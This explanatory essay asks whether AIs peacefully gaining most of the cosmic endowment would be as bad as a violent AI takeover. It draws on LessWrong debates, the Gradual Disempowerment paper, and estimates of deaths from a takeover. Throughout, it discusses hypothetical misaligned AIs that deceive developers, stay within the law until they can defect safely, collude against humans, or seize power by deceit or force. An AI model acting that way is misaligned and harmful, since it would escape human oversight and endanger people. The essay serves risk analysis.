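# Whether Losing the Cosmos to AI Without Violence Is as Bad as a Violent AI Takeover

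## The question and why people answer it differently

Much research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deals with violent takeover, in which AIs whose aims conflict with those of their makers seize effectively all power by force or the threat of it, probably killing many people. AIs might also gain this power without hurting anyone. They could earn money, buy property, take positions of authority that people gave them and build settlements in space, until they controlled most of the matter and energy that a civilization from Earth could ever use. People would live on, perhaps very comfortably, with the small remainder. Researchers disagree about how bad such a non-violent loss would be. Some think it would be about as bad as a violent takeover, because most of what matters lies in how those resources are used. Others think it would be far less bad, or no catastrophe at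 all.

### The exchange of January 2024

The disagreement surfaced in a few comments on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers argue about AI risk. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted a long report there on 26 January 2024, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They argued that an AI able to do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have to pursue distant outcomes persistently, despite unforeseen obstacles. In their view, current training methods shape such an AI's goals only loosely, so it would probably end up with goals its developers did not want, slip out of their control and act on those goals. They thought the results were very unlikely to be "compatible with human empowerment or survival".

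Humans could survive without staying empowered, though, and Matthew Barnett (a different Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize) raised this possibility in the comments. He argued that AIs could get rich legally and would have little reason to rob or kill anyone. He imagined AIs owning 99.99% of the universe and humans 0.01%, with every human many orders of magnitude richer than today because the universe is so large. If Gillen and Peter Barnett meant to count that as a catastrophe, he wrote, they should say so much more clearly. One of the two replied that they did not mean this, and agreed that it would be extremely misleading to apply the word, without warning, to futures in which everyone is better off in every way.

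Ryan Greenblatt, a member of technical staff at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first questioned whether AIs would keep such earnings at all, given that people could train competing AIs. Setting that doubt aside, he pointed out that AIs in Barnett's scenario gain control over a high fraction of the cosmic endowment, and said that what happens with the endowment was "maybe about 95% of what I care about". The peaceful outcome therefore seemed to him "probably about as bad as violent takeover", though he allowed that selection effects on the AIs might make the two outcomes differ.

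Matthew Barnett and Greenblatt could agree on every fact in the example and still disagree about how bad it is. Barnett compares people's position with their position today and finds them vastly better off. Greenblatt considers the whole future that people might have shaped and finds that AI controls nearly all of it. Much of the later dispute comes from this difference in what people count, and only part of it from predictions about AI.

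### The cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the universe is expanding at a growing rate, which keeps carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of any ship limited by the speed of light. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that observers will also see less and less of the universe over time if a cosmological constant (an energy of empty space that drives the expansion) dominates it, as current evidence suggests. The paper also finds eternal life built out of matter implausible in any universe, which would limit the endowment in time as well as space. These limits help the comparison because it makes sense to speak of AIs or humans holding a share of the endowment only if it has a definite size.

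The quantity within those limits is enormous. The Milky Way alone contains something like a hundred billion stars, and ships travelling close to the speed of light could reach billions of other galaxies. Slower ships or a later start would lower the number. If it were one billion, to take a round figure, the human 0.01% in Barnett's example would be a hundred thousand galaxies, or one for every eighty thousand people now alive. Humans could thus lose nearly all the galaxies to AIs, which would hold 9,999 times as many, and still be far richer than anyone in history.

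Distance would also make the division hard to revise. Settlements far enough apart lose contact as the space between them expands, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) examines this kind of limit. Nobody at home could then correct what distant settlers were doing, whether human or machine.

### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses the term for AIs that go "egregiously" against their developer's intentions and aren't controlled by any other human group. An AI that thieves steal and use for their own projects is therefore not misaligned in this sense, however much harm it does.

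Misalignment can arise without anyone wanting it. Developers mostly train AI systems on their outward behaviour, rewarding some responses and discouraging others. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Peter Barnett stress that many different goals are consistent with the same behaviour in training. For example, one AI might try to help its users while another tries to get high ratings from them. The two act alike as long as helping is the easiest way to get a high rating, but they act differently once the second AI finds an easier way. Gillen and Peter Barnett add that an AI capable of new science must keep learning new facts and skills, which takes it further and further from the situations its developers tested it in. They don't claim that the problem is insoluble, and they wrote that the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously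 capable.

A misaligned AI is one that fails to carry out somebody's intentions, and we can infer little from that about what it would do with a billion galaxies. It might fill them with something worthless, or with something its developers never intended but many people would still find good. We therefore need a separate argument to establish how bad the consequences would be.

### The judgements inside Greenblatt's reply

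Greenblatt reached his verdict in only a few lines because he assumed answers to three questions: how much the long run matters, what AIs would do with the cosmos, and which AIs would end up controlling it. People who reject the verdict may be rejecting any one of these assumptions.

Greenblatt's 95% is a weight within his own values, not a probability or a share of resources, so it is unrelated to the 99.99% in Barnett's example. The long-run weight, f, is the share of everything a person cares about that depends on how the cosmic endowment is used. The rest, n = 1 − f, concerns people alive now and the near future. Greenblatt's f is about 0.95 and his n about 0.05.

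A high f fits with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, because people who live later count as much as people alive now and could vastly outnumber them. Stronger versions hold that effects on the far future usually outweigh all effects on the present. But counting lives alone would not produce Greenblatt's figure. Someone who valued every good life equally and added them up across a billion galaxies would arrive at an f so close to 1 that the eight billion people now living would make almost no difference to it. Reserving a twentieth for them suggests some further concern, and other people might reserve half, or nearly everything.

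Suppose for now that continued human control of the future scores 100 points, and that AIs would produce nothing of value with the endowment, however they obtained it. On Greenblatt's weights, a violent takeover that killed everyone would lose all 100 points, and a non-violent loss that left present people unharmed would lose 95, which is close enough to justify "about as bad". For a person whose f is 0.5, the violent takeover would still lose 100 points, but the non-violent loss would lose only 50.

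The result depends as much on the assumption that AIs would waste everything as it does on the weight. Retained value, v, is the fraction of the long-run value expected under human control that survives an outcome, and the calculation set it to zero. It could be higher because AIs might use their resources in ways that are good in themselves, such as creating beings with lives worth living, or because humans might do a great deal with what they keep. How much the humans' share adds to v depends on whether value keeps growing with resources. Someone who thinks a hundred thousand galaxies would be enough to nearly fulfil their hopes for humanity can regard most of the value as safe. Someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing worlds are twice as good will see 0.01% of the resources as about 0.01% of the value.

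*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that even a takeover without extinction would probably make the future much less good, with much worse things happening to the endowment. If that is right, v is low and Greenblatt's conclusion follows for anyone with a high f. If v were instead close to 1 on both routes, the main difference between them would be the fate of people alive at the time, and the violent route would be far worse even for Greenblatt. With v at 0.9, for instance, he would lose only 9.5 of the 95 points he gives to the long run. The total loss would then be 14.5 points for the violent takeover and 9.5 for the non-violent one, which few people would describe as about the same. A person can therefore fully share Greenblatt's concern for the long run but reject his conclusion because they expect AIs to do better with the future.

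Greenblatt mentioned selection effects only in parentheses, but on his own weights they could matter more than all the deaths in a violent takeover. These effects arise because the route to power determines which AIs end up with it. Violent takeover favours AIs that are willing to use force and good at using it, while lawful growth favours AIs that people are willing to employ and trust, or that outdo other AIs in business. The two routes may well empower AIs with different ultimate aims, which would then do different things with the galaxies. Greenblatt puts 95 points on the endowment and 5 on everything nearer, so a difference in v of slightly more than 0.05 between the routes would matter as much to him as the lives and freedom of everyone on Earth.

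He did not say which way the difference would go, and there are arguments both ways. An AI that won't kill for power may have other decent traits, which may lead it to use the cosmos better. But long competition might leave control with AIs that care about little except competing. An AI's restraint in its methods is at best indirect evidence about how good its ultimate aims are, and vice versa.

### Two losses measured against human control

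Both outcomes are bad or at least doubtful, and the baseline for judging them is a future in which people stay in control. That future could also go badly, because people might fight over the endowment, leave it idle or let a dictator have it. The 100 points above are an average over all such possibilities, good and bad. Someone who expects little from human control would see less loss in either outcome. Anyone who expects AIs to use the cosmos better than people would (a v above 1) would count a non-violent loss as a gain, provided that people alive now came to no harm.

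The two outcomes are "about as bad" only relative to the value that Greenblatt places on the endowment. His weights put the gap between them at 5 points out of 100, but those 5 points include the deaths of some eight billion people. By ordinary standards, any event that killed so many would be the worst in history.

How bad an outcome would be is a separate question from how likely it is, but the two are easily confused because writers on AI risk define "takeover" differently. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* excludes power that AIs acquire through payment or trade with humans, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. Barnett's lawful scenario therefore falls outside its definition, and an estimate of the chance of takeover in that sense leaves out many non-violent losses. The disempowerment described in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is much closer to Barnett's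 scenario. People survive and can live as well as fairly modest resources allow, but they permanently hold only a tiny part of the endowment. The post calls this a likely result if the current course of development soon leads to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that even slight concern for human welfare might be enough for AIs to keep people comfortable, because doing so would take so little of their resources.

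## Specifying the two outcomes

The two outcomes are harder to tell apart when AIs gain power without either attacking people or trading honestly with them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power gained through deals that the AIs largely keep. It also excludes futures in which digital post-humans, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable part of the power. A takeover under this definition doesn't require any deaths, although Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die in one. An AI that gained power by deception without hurting anybody would therefore have carried out a takeover, and so would one that bought up the economy with promises it later broke.

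AIs could come to control most of the cosmic endowment without killing anyone in at least four ways, which deserve different verdicts.

| Route | Who consented | What humans keep | Whether people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs earn or buy resources under the law | Everyone who sold to them or hired them, but nobody agreed to the total | The proceeds, their other property and their legal rights | Yes, through taxes or new laws, as long as people still control the state |
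| Institutions slowly stop answering to humans | Nobody agreed to the result, though many people chose to use AI at each step | Formal rights and votes, and perhaps high incomes | With difficulty, because the institutions that could act no longer need people |
| Humans knowingly hand over control | Those who made the decision, but not dissenters or later generations | Whatever they reserved for themselves in the terms | Only if the terms include a way back and the AIs honour it |
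| AIs gain control by deceit | Nobody, since any apparent consent rests on lies | Whatever the AIs choose to leave | Probably not, because the AIs would expect the attempt |

Even on the lawful route, people may consent to individual transfers without consenting to the overall result. Someone who sells a mining claim on an asteroid may get a fair price, but no one asks her whether AIs should own the asteroid belt. A knowing handover is harder to object to. If people thought about it for a long time, found the AIs trustworthy and then gave them the galaxies, they would be exercising human control, though the decision might still be a mistake or be made by a few powerful people.

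Whatever the route, the loss becomes permanent once AIs have settled galaxies too distant for anyone on Earth to call them back.

Takeover by deceit is hard to classify. Judged by the number of deaths, it belongs with lawful purchase. But AIs that lie to gain power reveal something about their character, so anyone worried about which AIs end up in control may want to group deceit with violence. An AI could also combine routes, for example by trading honestly for thirty years and then cheating.

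### Why AIs might stay within the law

Matthew Barnett made his case for the lawful route in LessWrong comments in January 2024. If AI abilities increase smoothly, he argued, there could be a long period in which no single AI is stronger than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs. During that period, an AI that wants something would have to choose between fighting and bargaining for it.

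Fighting is risky and can be damaging for the attacker. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that people would probably hit back by trying to shut the attacker down. They would use the AIs still under their control and might find allies among the others. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues more generally that even an AI with the right kind of agency and goals would rationally seek takeover only if its overall incentives favoured doing so.

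AIs that bargained instead, selling their labour on an open market, could become vastly richer than humans, so Barnett thought they would gain little by also overthrowing the system. He compared an AI attacking humans to remove a threat with Jeff Bezos stealing from a minimum-wage worker for the same reason. He granted that AIs acting together could easily kill everyone, but the same gap in strength would mean that humans posed no real threat, so the AIs would have almost no reason to kill them.

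The last step in Barnett's argument is that AIs would own property and want protection from one another, so any AI that helped strip humans of their wealth would weaken rules it relied on itself. He argued that well-functioning societies don't take the wealth of everyone over eighty because younger people would then wonder whether they were next. AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones appeared, which gives them a similar reason to protect those who can no longer compete. Humans could then live on their capital and on something like pensions.

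One of the two writers Barnett criticised replied that misaligned AIs would obey the law, or seem to, while they gathered skills, money and trust, and would break it once they could do so safely. If that is right, we can infer little about their future behaviour from decades of honest trade, because an AI that values the law and an AI that is waiting for its chance would behave alike.

The same writer raised the possibility that AIs could collude to disempower humans and share the universe among themselves, and saw no strong reason for AIs capable of this to share it with humans instead. Barnett expected some AIs to coordinate much better than people do, but doubted they would form a natural, unified coalition against all humans. Another participant thought the original scenario was reasonably likely to end in violent conflict, with a probability closer to 70% than 95%.

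Another commenter accepted Barnett's picture of slow growth and many law-abiding AIs, but supposed that the AIs cared about humans roughly as much as humans care about flies. People would then eventually have nothing to trade and no leverage, and mining their cities for raw materials would be worth far more than their labour. The commenter had the impression that weaker human groups had fared badly in comparable situations, even when the stronger side was politically divided. Barnett answered that people would still own capital and that, to keep the legal system stable, AIs would uphold the laws protecting it.

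Much therefore depends on the property step. If humans offer nothing and threaten nothing, AIs have no reason to attack them, but also no selfish reason to leave them any land unless taking it would endanger the AIs' own property. It might not, since colonial governments protected settlers' property from other settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. Old people are safe partly because everyone hopes to become old. An AI may expect to become obsolete, but it will never become human, so AIs could agree on a rule that protects outdated AIs and leaves people out. Barnett gives good reasons to expect AIs to behave lawfully for a long time, but weaker reasons to expect this to last.

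Bales is similarly unsure. Using force to control people makes sense for an AI only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower humans but still weak enough to benefit from their labour or fear their resistance. AIs might pass through this zone as they improve, or the zone might not exist. Even in the zone, trade could be more efficient than force for getting people's labour and keeping them peaceful. But an AI with a goal that takes unlimited resources could ruin people whether or not it is in the zone, by using up what they live on. Bales considers it an open question whether AIs will have such goals.

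### How people could lose control without anyone seizing it

The second route in the table doesn't require a scheming AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI did what its operators asked. They observe that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and cooperation, so they can't neglect people too badly for too long. AI could remove this dependence, which we rarely notice because we have never seen a society without it.

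In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore do most of the producing, and they decide most of what gets produced by spending their wages. Firms that let AIs do the work and make the decisions would outcompete firms that insisted on human oversight. Once investors and students expected this, they would invest less in human skills, which would speed up the shift to AI. As wages disappeared, so would much of the spending that directs production towards what people want.

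Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their populations. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated its police and army would need its citizens even less. It would have no human soldiers who could refuse orders, and it might predict protests and stop them before they started. Elections could continue while AIs drafted, interpreted and applied laws that had become too complex for people to follow.

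The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so those that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AIs created culture, spread it and made up much of its audience. Human culture need not decline as a result. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states.

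Using one of these systems to correct the others can move the problem from one system to another. For example, if a government replaces lost wages with a universal basic income, people still have money to spend, but they depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also use their wealth to influence law and public opinion.

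Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence continues to shrink. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The future Barnett describes, in which humans own 0.01% of the universe, is an extreme case of relative disempowerment. He sees little wrong with it, but Kulveit and colleagues call such an outcome "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fall.

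Their case relies on incentives and historical comparisons, which make the process plausible but don't show how likely it is. One obvious objection is that people would have loyal AI advisers to warn them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, called this the biggest reason for hope in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. But he worried that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. He also thought governments may not let citizens have AIs that are good at organising resistance to the government.

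### Whether a peaceful loss stays peaceful

Duvenaud expects the early years to be pleasant, with cheap goods and services and people enjoying their luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes later, when the economy has doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, is scarce again. A few people living on an acre would then be using space and sunlight that could support perhaps millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might see this as "criminally decadent".

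Formal ownership might not protect people. The English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution held the land and had political connections, yet as Duvenaud understands it, they largely missed out on the new wealth and ended up slightly poorer. People who formally owned a giant machine economy, but neither produced anything nor understood how it worked, would be in a similar position. They could lose their property without outright theft, just as ordinary property taxes already push some old people out of houses that are too big for them.

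His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a negligible part of the solar system, let alone the universe, so AIs would give up almost nothing by permanently setting aside some of it for humans. Duvenaud asked who would make that deal. A city with a single government can decide to protect a forest where monkeys live. If the city instead grows plot by plot, whoever lives beside the forest has a lot to gain by taking the next strip of it. Similarly, leaving people alone could require little sacrifice from AIs as a group but a lot from the particular AIs next door. He concluded that stable good outcomes probably require strong global coordination, and worried that people would lose their influence before it arrived. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against humans collecting a small rent forever. But he thought the most likely course was a period of gradual loss followed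 by something faster, such as a coup, once much of the military was automated.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about people's comfort. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of what humans take from them, but superintelligent AIs (far more capable than any person) would have no use for humans and so no such reason to make their lives worse. The post also relies on AIs caring slightly about people, much as people would probably care about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were safe and took almost no resources. Training on human writing might give AIs this much concern, but they would also have to pass it on to all their successors.

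Commenters on the post were less confident. One called the balance very fragile, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if AIs valued them slightly more. Another observed that the sunlight Earth needs might be no larger a share of AIs' resources than a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't hand those dollars to everyone who could use them. The post's author replied that humanity as a whole is a much more noticeable cause than any one person, and that people do give to causes of that kind. This reply helps if the AIs in charge can act together, but it doesn't address Duvenaud's worry about the neighbour.

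The comparison with violent takeover depends on how we treat this uncertainty. If "non-violent loss" means that AIs never kill anyone, the outcome is less likely if Duvenaud's worries are right, but no worse. If it means only that AIs gain control peacefully, the chance of later deaths makes the outcome worse. Mixing the two readings could skew the comparison by setting a loss that stays peaceful forever against a takeover in all its possible forms.

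### What people lose if the peace lasts

Suppose it does last, and everyone is rich. Bales offers a way to describe what is still missing. He distinguishes power over others, the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things oneself, above all to build a flourishing life. From these he develops three forms of disempowerment. The first is domination, which people suffer when someone has illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach who trains willing players for their own good has power over them but doesn't dominate them. The second is incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a good life. The third is disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

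People in Barnett's future can do far more than anyone can today, so they are not incapacitated, but they are almost completely disenfranchised. Bales gives a similar example, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. Bales imagines this could happen because AIs care a little about people, or because people have weapons destructive enough to make an attack not worth the risk.

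Domination is harder to judge. AIs that owned nearly everything could presumably coerce people whenever they liked. On an account of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, which Bales mentions without taking a side, having that ability is enough for domination, even if the AIs never use it. AIs might avoid this by setting up institutions that limited their own power over humans, but people would have to trust the AIs to keep those institutions going.

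Wealth would not make up for everything, even if it included a small share of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts as reachable. With too little matter, people could never grow to match the strongest AIs. After the stars have burned out, a small share would also support fewer people or shorter lives than a large one. The post adds that humanity could have got much more by waiting, perhaps for a thousand years, before building such AIs.

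Bales hesitates to call the galactic example disempowerment, because humanity can still create a flourishing civilization. He thinks whether it counts depends partly on whether the AIs build something morally desirable with their share, and partly on whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it demands vast resources if they are available. He also separates judging such a world in advance from judging it once it exists. If AIs had moral status and far outnumbered people in a mixed society, it might be fair for them to have most of the say, but it would not follow that people ought to create that society. Anyone considering a knowing handover is judging in advance, when refusing wrongs no one who already exists.

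### Whether it is an existential catastrophe

Barnett objects to calling the future he describes a catastrophe. He seems right in ordinary English, and one of the writers he criticised largely conceded the point. But "existential catastrophe" is a technical term with competing definitions, and whether this future counts as one depends on which definition is used.

The narrowest definitions of existential catastrophe require extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) refines them into "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". A non-violent loss doesn't qualify, because people survive. Even a violent takeover that killed every human might not qualify if the AIs were sentient. Greaves looks for a broader definition because this one leaves out disasters such as permanent worldwide totalitarian rule.

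Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom, who did most to establish the term, has a 2014 definition, quoted by Bales, that includes events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Existential catastrophe* states explicitly that such a catastrophe can happen even if humanity survives indefinitely. Being confined forever to a tiny fraction of the cosmos would seem to be a clear case, at least for people who think that value keeps growing with resources.

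It is less clear whose potential counts. AIs built on Earth are Earth-originating intelligent life, so on Bostrom's wording, their control of the cosmos is a catastrophe only if they use it undesirably. *Are existential risks just about humanity* reads Ord's definition as covering humanity's "descendants" as well as *Homo sapiens*, but a misaligned AI may or may not count as a descendant. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* excludes sufficiently alien AIs from the future of humanity unless that future, on reflection, endorses them as a good part of itself.

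A third approach avoids the question of descent by counting value directly. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves takes this to mean the value of humanity's future, or what would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. She suggests that a "large fraction" could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

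If present people come to no harm, a non-violent loss destroys a share f × (1 − v) of everything a person cares about. In Greenblatt's example, with f at 0.95 and v at zero, the loss is 95%, which passes both thresholds. If AIs preserved a tenth of the long-run value, the loss would be 85.5% and would pass only the lower threshold. For someone with an f of 0.5, the loss is at most 50%, so it isn't an existential catastrophe on either threshold. People need to know f and v before they can tell whether the loss is an existential catastrophe, so that label can't settle the dispute.

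Greaves accepts that AIs could replace humans as the dominant species without this being a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if they were also intelligent and sentient. Even AIs that felt nothing might create many other beings with good lives. Ord and Cotton-Barratt proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A peaceful loss of control to sufficiently good AIs could in principle be such an event.

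Gradual loss raises a further difficulty because these definitions are mostly about single events. If the expected value of the future fell gradually over fifty years, no single year might account for half of it. And if everybody saw the end coming, expectations would already have fallen by the time it arrived, so the final step would look minor. Greaves considers one version that measures the fall in expected value between two dates, using objective chances instead of anyone's beliefs. On that version, the fifty years together could be an existential catastrophe even though no event within them was. She illustrates the use of objective chances with a dictatorship that has secretly become impossible to remove while the public still hopes to overthrow it. The catastrophe happens when the dictatorship becomes permanent, even if people find out later. People who had lost control to AIs might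 similarly keep voting for decades after their votes had stopped making any difference.

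## Counting what people alive now would lose

The most obvious difference between the two outcomes is the number of deaths. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation, and that human extinction would be about 25% likely. He calls the topic very speculative, and these are rough judgements without data or a formal model behind them. But he breaks them into parts, so readers can see where they disagree.

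The 50% is an average over futures ranging from ones where hardly anybody dies to ones where everybody does. It also includes some fates that aren't death in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it. He would say the same of people whom an AI scanned and turned into software ("uploaded") without their consent, unless they were fine with it on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

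### Three ways a takeover could kill people

Killing people could help AIs take over or hold on to power afterwards. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs are more likely to kill on a large scale, because they would find it harder to be sure of success without it. Earlier failed attempts could add to the deaths. But AIs might need human allies for a while, and killing could drive them away. He guesses that the takeover itself would kill 25% of people in expectation and carry a 5% chance of extinction, assuming the industrial growth that follows doesn't cause extinction anyway.

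In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt said he found it moderately persuasive that human coups typically kill only a small fraction of a country's people. One commenter objected that coup leaders hold back because they want a population to rule, which AIs wouldn't need. Another worried that an AI with enough robots to rebuild afterwards could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

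Industrial expansion is the largest cause of extinction in his estimate, and it requires no hostility. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as physics allowed might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. He puts the chance that a high fraction of people die this way at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction. Expected deaths come to about 30% of people. Half of that comes from extinction, and the rest is split roughly equally between futures where a high fraction die and futures where a smaller fraction do.

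An AI might also actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Much of the material AIs learn from is about humans, so an AI could develop odd preferences about humans in particular. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, partly because he expects that an AI that reflected on such a preference would settle on a less specific one.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
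|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself (if expansion doesn't cause extinction) | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | No figure |

If we treat the causes as independent, the chance of avoiding extinction from all three is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is then about 22%, close to Greenblatt's final estimate of 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die from all causes, which adds about 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about 50% of people, or some four billion at today's population.

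### Why a small motive might save people

The figure for industrial expansion would be far higher if the AIs had to give up a lot to spare humans. Greenblatt thinks they would give up extremely little, mainly through a delay. They could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they moved everyone in, and then carry on. He estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Some galaxies would move out of reach in that time, but the AIs would lose well under a billionth of their long-run resources.

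Keeping the Earth in good condition would take a larger share of resources than keeping people in shelters, though he thinks probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Once the expansion was well under way, patient AIs could give humanity a whole star and lose very little, since a star is a tiny part of several billion galaxies.

AIs would therefore need only a very weak motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly about humans, or others might give them something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt suggests this could happen through a deal with aliens the AIs later meet, or through "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive from some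 source.

Even if AIs have a small motive to protect people, Greenblatt gives about a 20% chance that it won't save anyone. Some AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose them more than one part in a million of what they want. Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. An AI might also never get around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying the 85% chance that a small motive exists by the 80% chance that it is enough gives about 70%. Greenblatt then raises this slightly, because AIs might care a good deal about people (he says 30%) or might not want to expand quickly.

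A small motive to spare people would help prevent only the deaths caused by the AI's expansion. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people might still kill them if that noticeably improved its chances of taking over.

### Whether slight caring leads to slight spending

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that Greenblatt's reasoning contains a fallacy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend her whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer an extra galaxy to keeping humans. A billionth of four billion galaxies is still four galaxies, so giving up even that tiny share would be a large loss in absolute terms.

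Greenblatt replied that he means the kind of caring in which an agent is willing to set aside a small fraction of its resources for something, however much it turns out to have. As evidence that such motives exist, he pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepted that preferences that depend on what else the resources could be used for would lose out to the galaxies, and that AIs interested only in the final arrangement of matter would spare nobody.

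Greenblatt's critics doubted that advanced AIs would care in this way. One thought such caring was a human quirk that would get in the way of a highly capable mind. Another suggested that an AI might care as much about each of a vast number of other minor causes as about humanity, and couldn't accept a delay for every one. Greenblatt's reply shows that the motive his argument needs is coherent and that some people have it, but humans are his only example, and he doesn't show that AIs will have it too.

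Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Lawfare describes as predicting an alien mind with strange purposes and little use for humans. Soares doubts that even a real preference about humans would protect the people alive now. Replying to Greenblatt, he argued that any weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. In his view, an AI that liked being near contented humans might prefer to make its own, just as a child who wants a pet can sometimes be satisfied with a plush toy.

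A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but couldn't give more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would have even a slight motive to keep people alive. The reader gave about 1% to AIs acquiring suitable preferences in training, 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The figure for training was low because the reader thought that making an AI care about people for their own sake would require developers to get a lot right, and that if they managed it, the AI probably wouldn't seize power. The AIs that did take over would be those in which the developers had failed. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep the rest of his calculation, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from about 70% to about 10%.

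Greenblatt answered a similar challenge by saying that AIs are reasonably likely to acquire some respect for what existing beings want, even if companies align them no better than is commercially useful. After more discussion he became a little less optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive at 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at 75%, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. If these were independent, the chance of at least one being true would be about 84%, almost exactly his original estimate. But he agreed that they're correlated, because both depend on how natural it is for minds to be kind to weaker ones, so the combined chance should be lower. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion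 kills most people, or does something as bad to them, from 25% to perhaps 35%. His estimate for something effectively like extinction remained about 25%.

### Estimates from 2026

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, Levin estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He expects superintelligent AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Across all futures, including those without a takeover, he gives a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

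Levin doubts that billions would die as a side effect of industry while the rest lived on. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they overflow, and an army can protect civilians until it collapses. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody, though the fatal ones often kill everyone on board. He also notes that current AIs that defy people often seem to have lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might not reason calmly enough to see that sparing humans would take few resources.

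The airliner comparison is the weakest part of Levin's case, because an AI, unlike a crash, can stop at a chosen number of deaths. Greenblatt had asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances at all compared with killing 30%. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, because Greenblatt's shelters work only if the AIs have already made resistance hopeless without killing most people.

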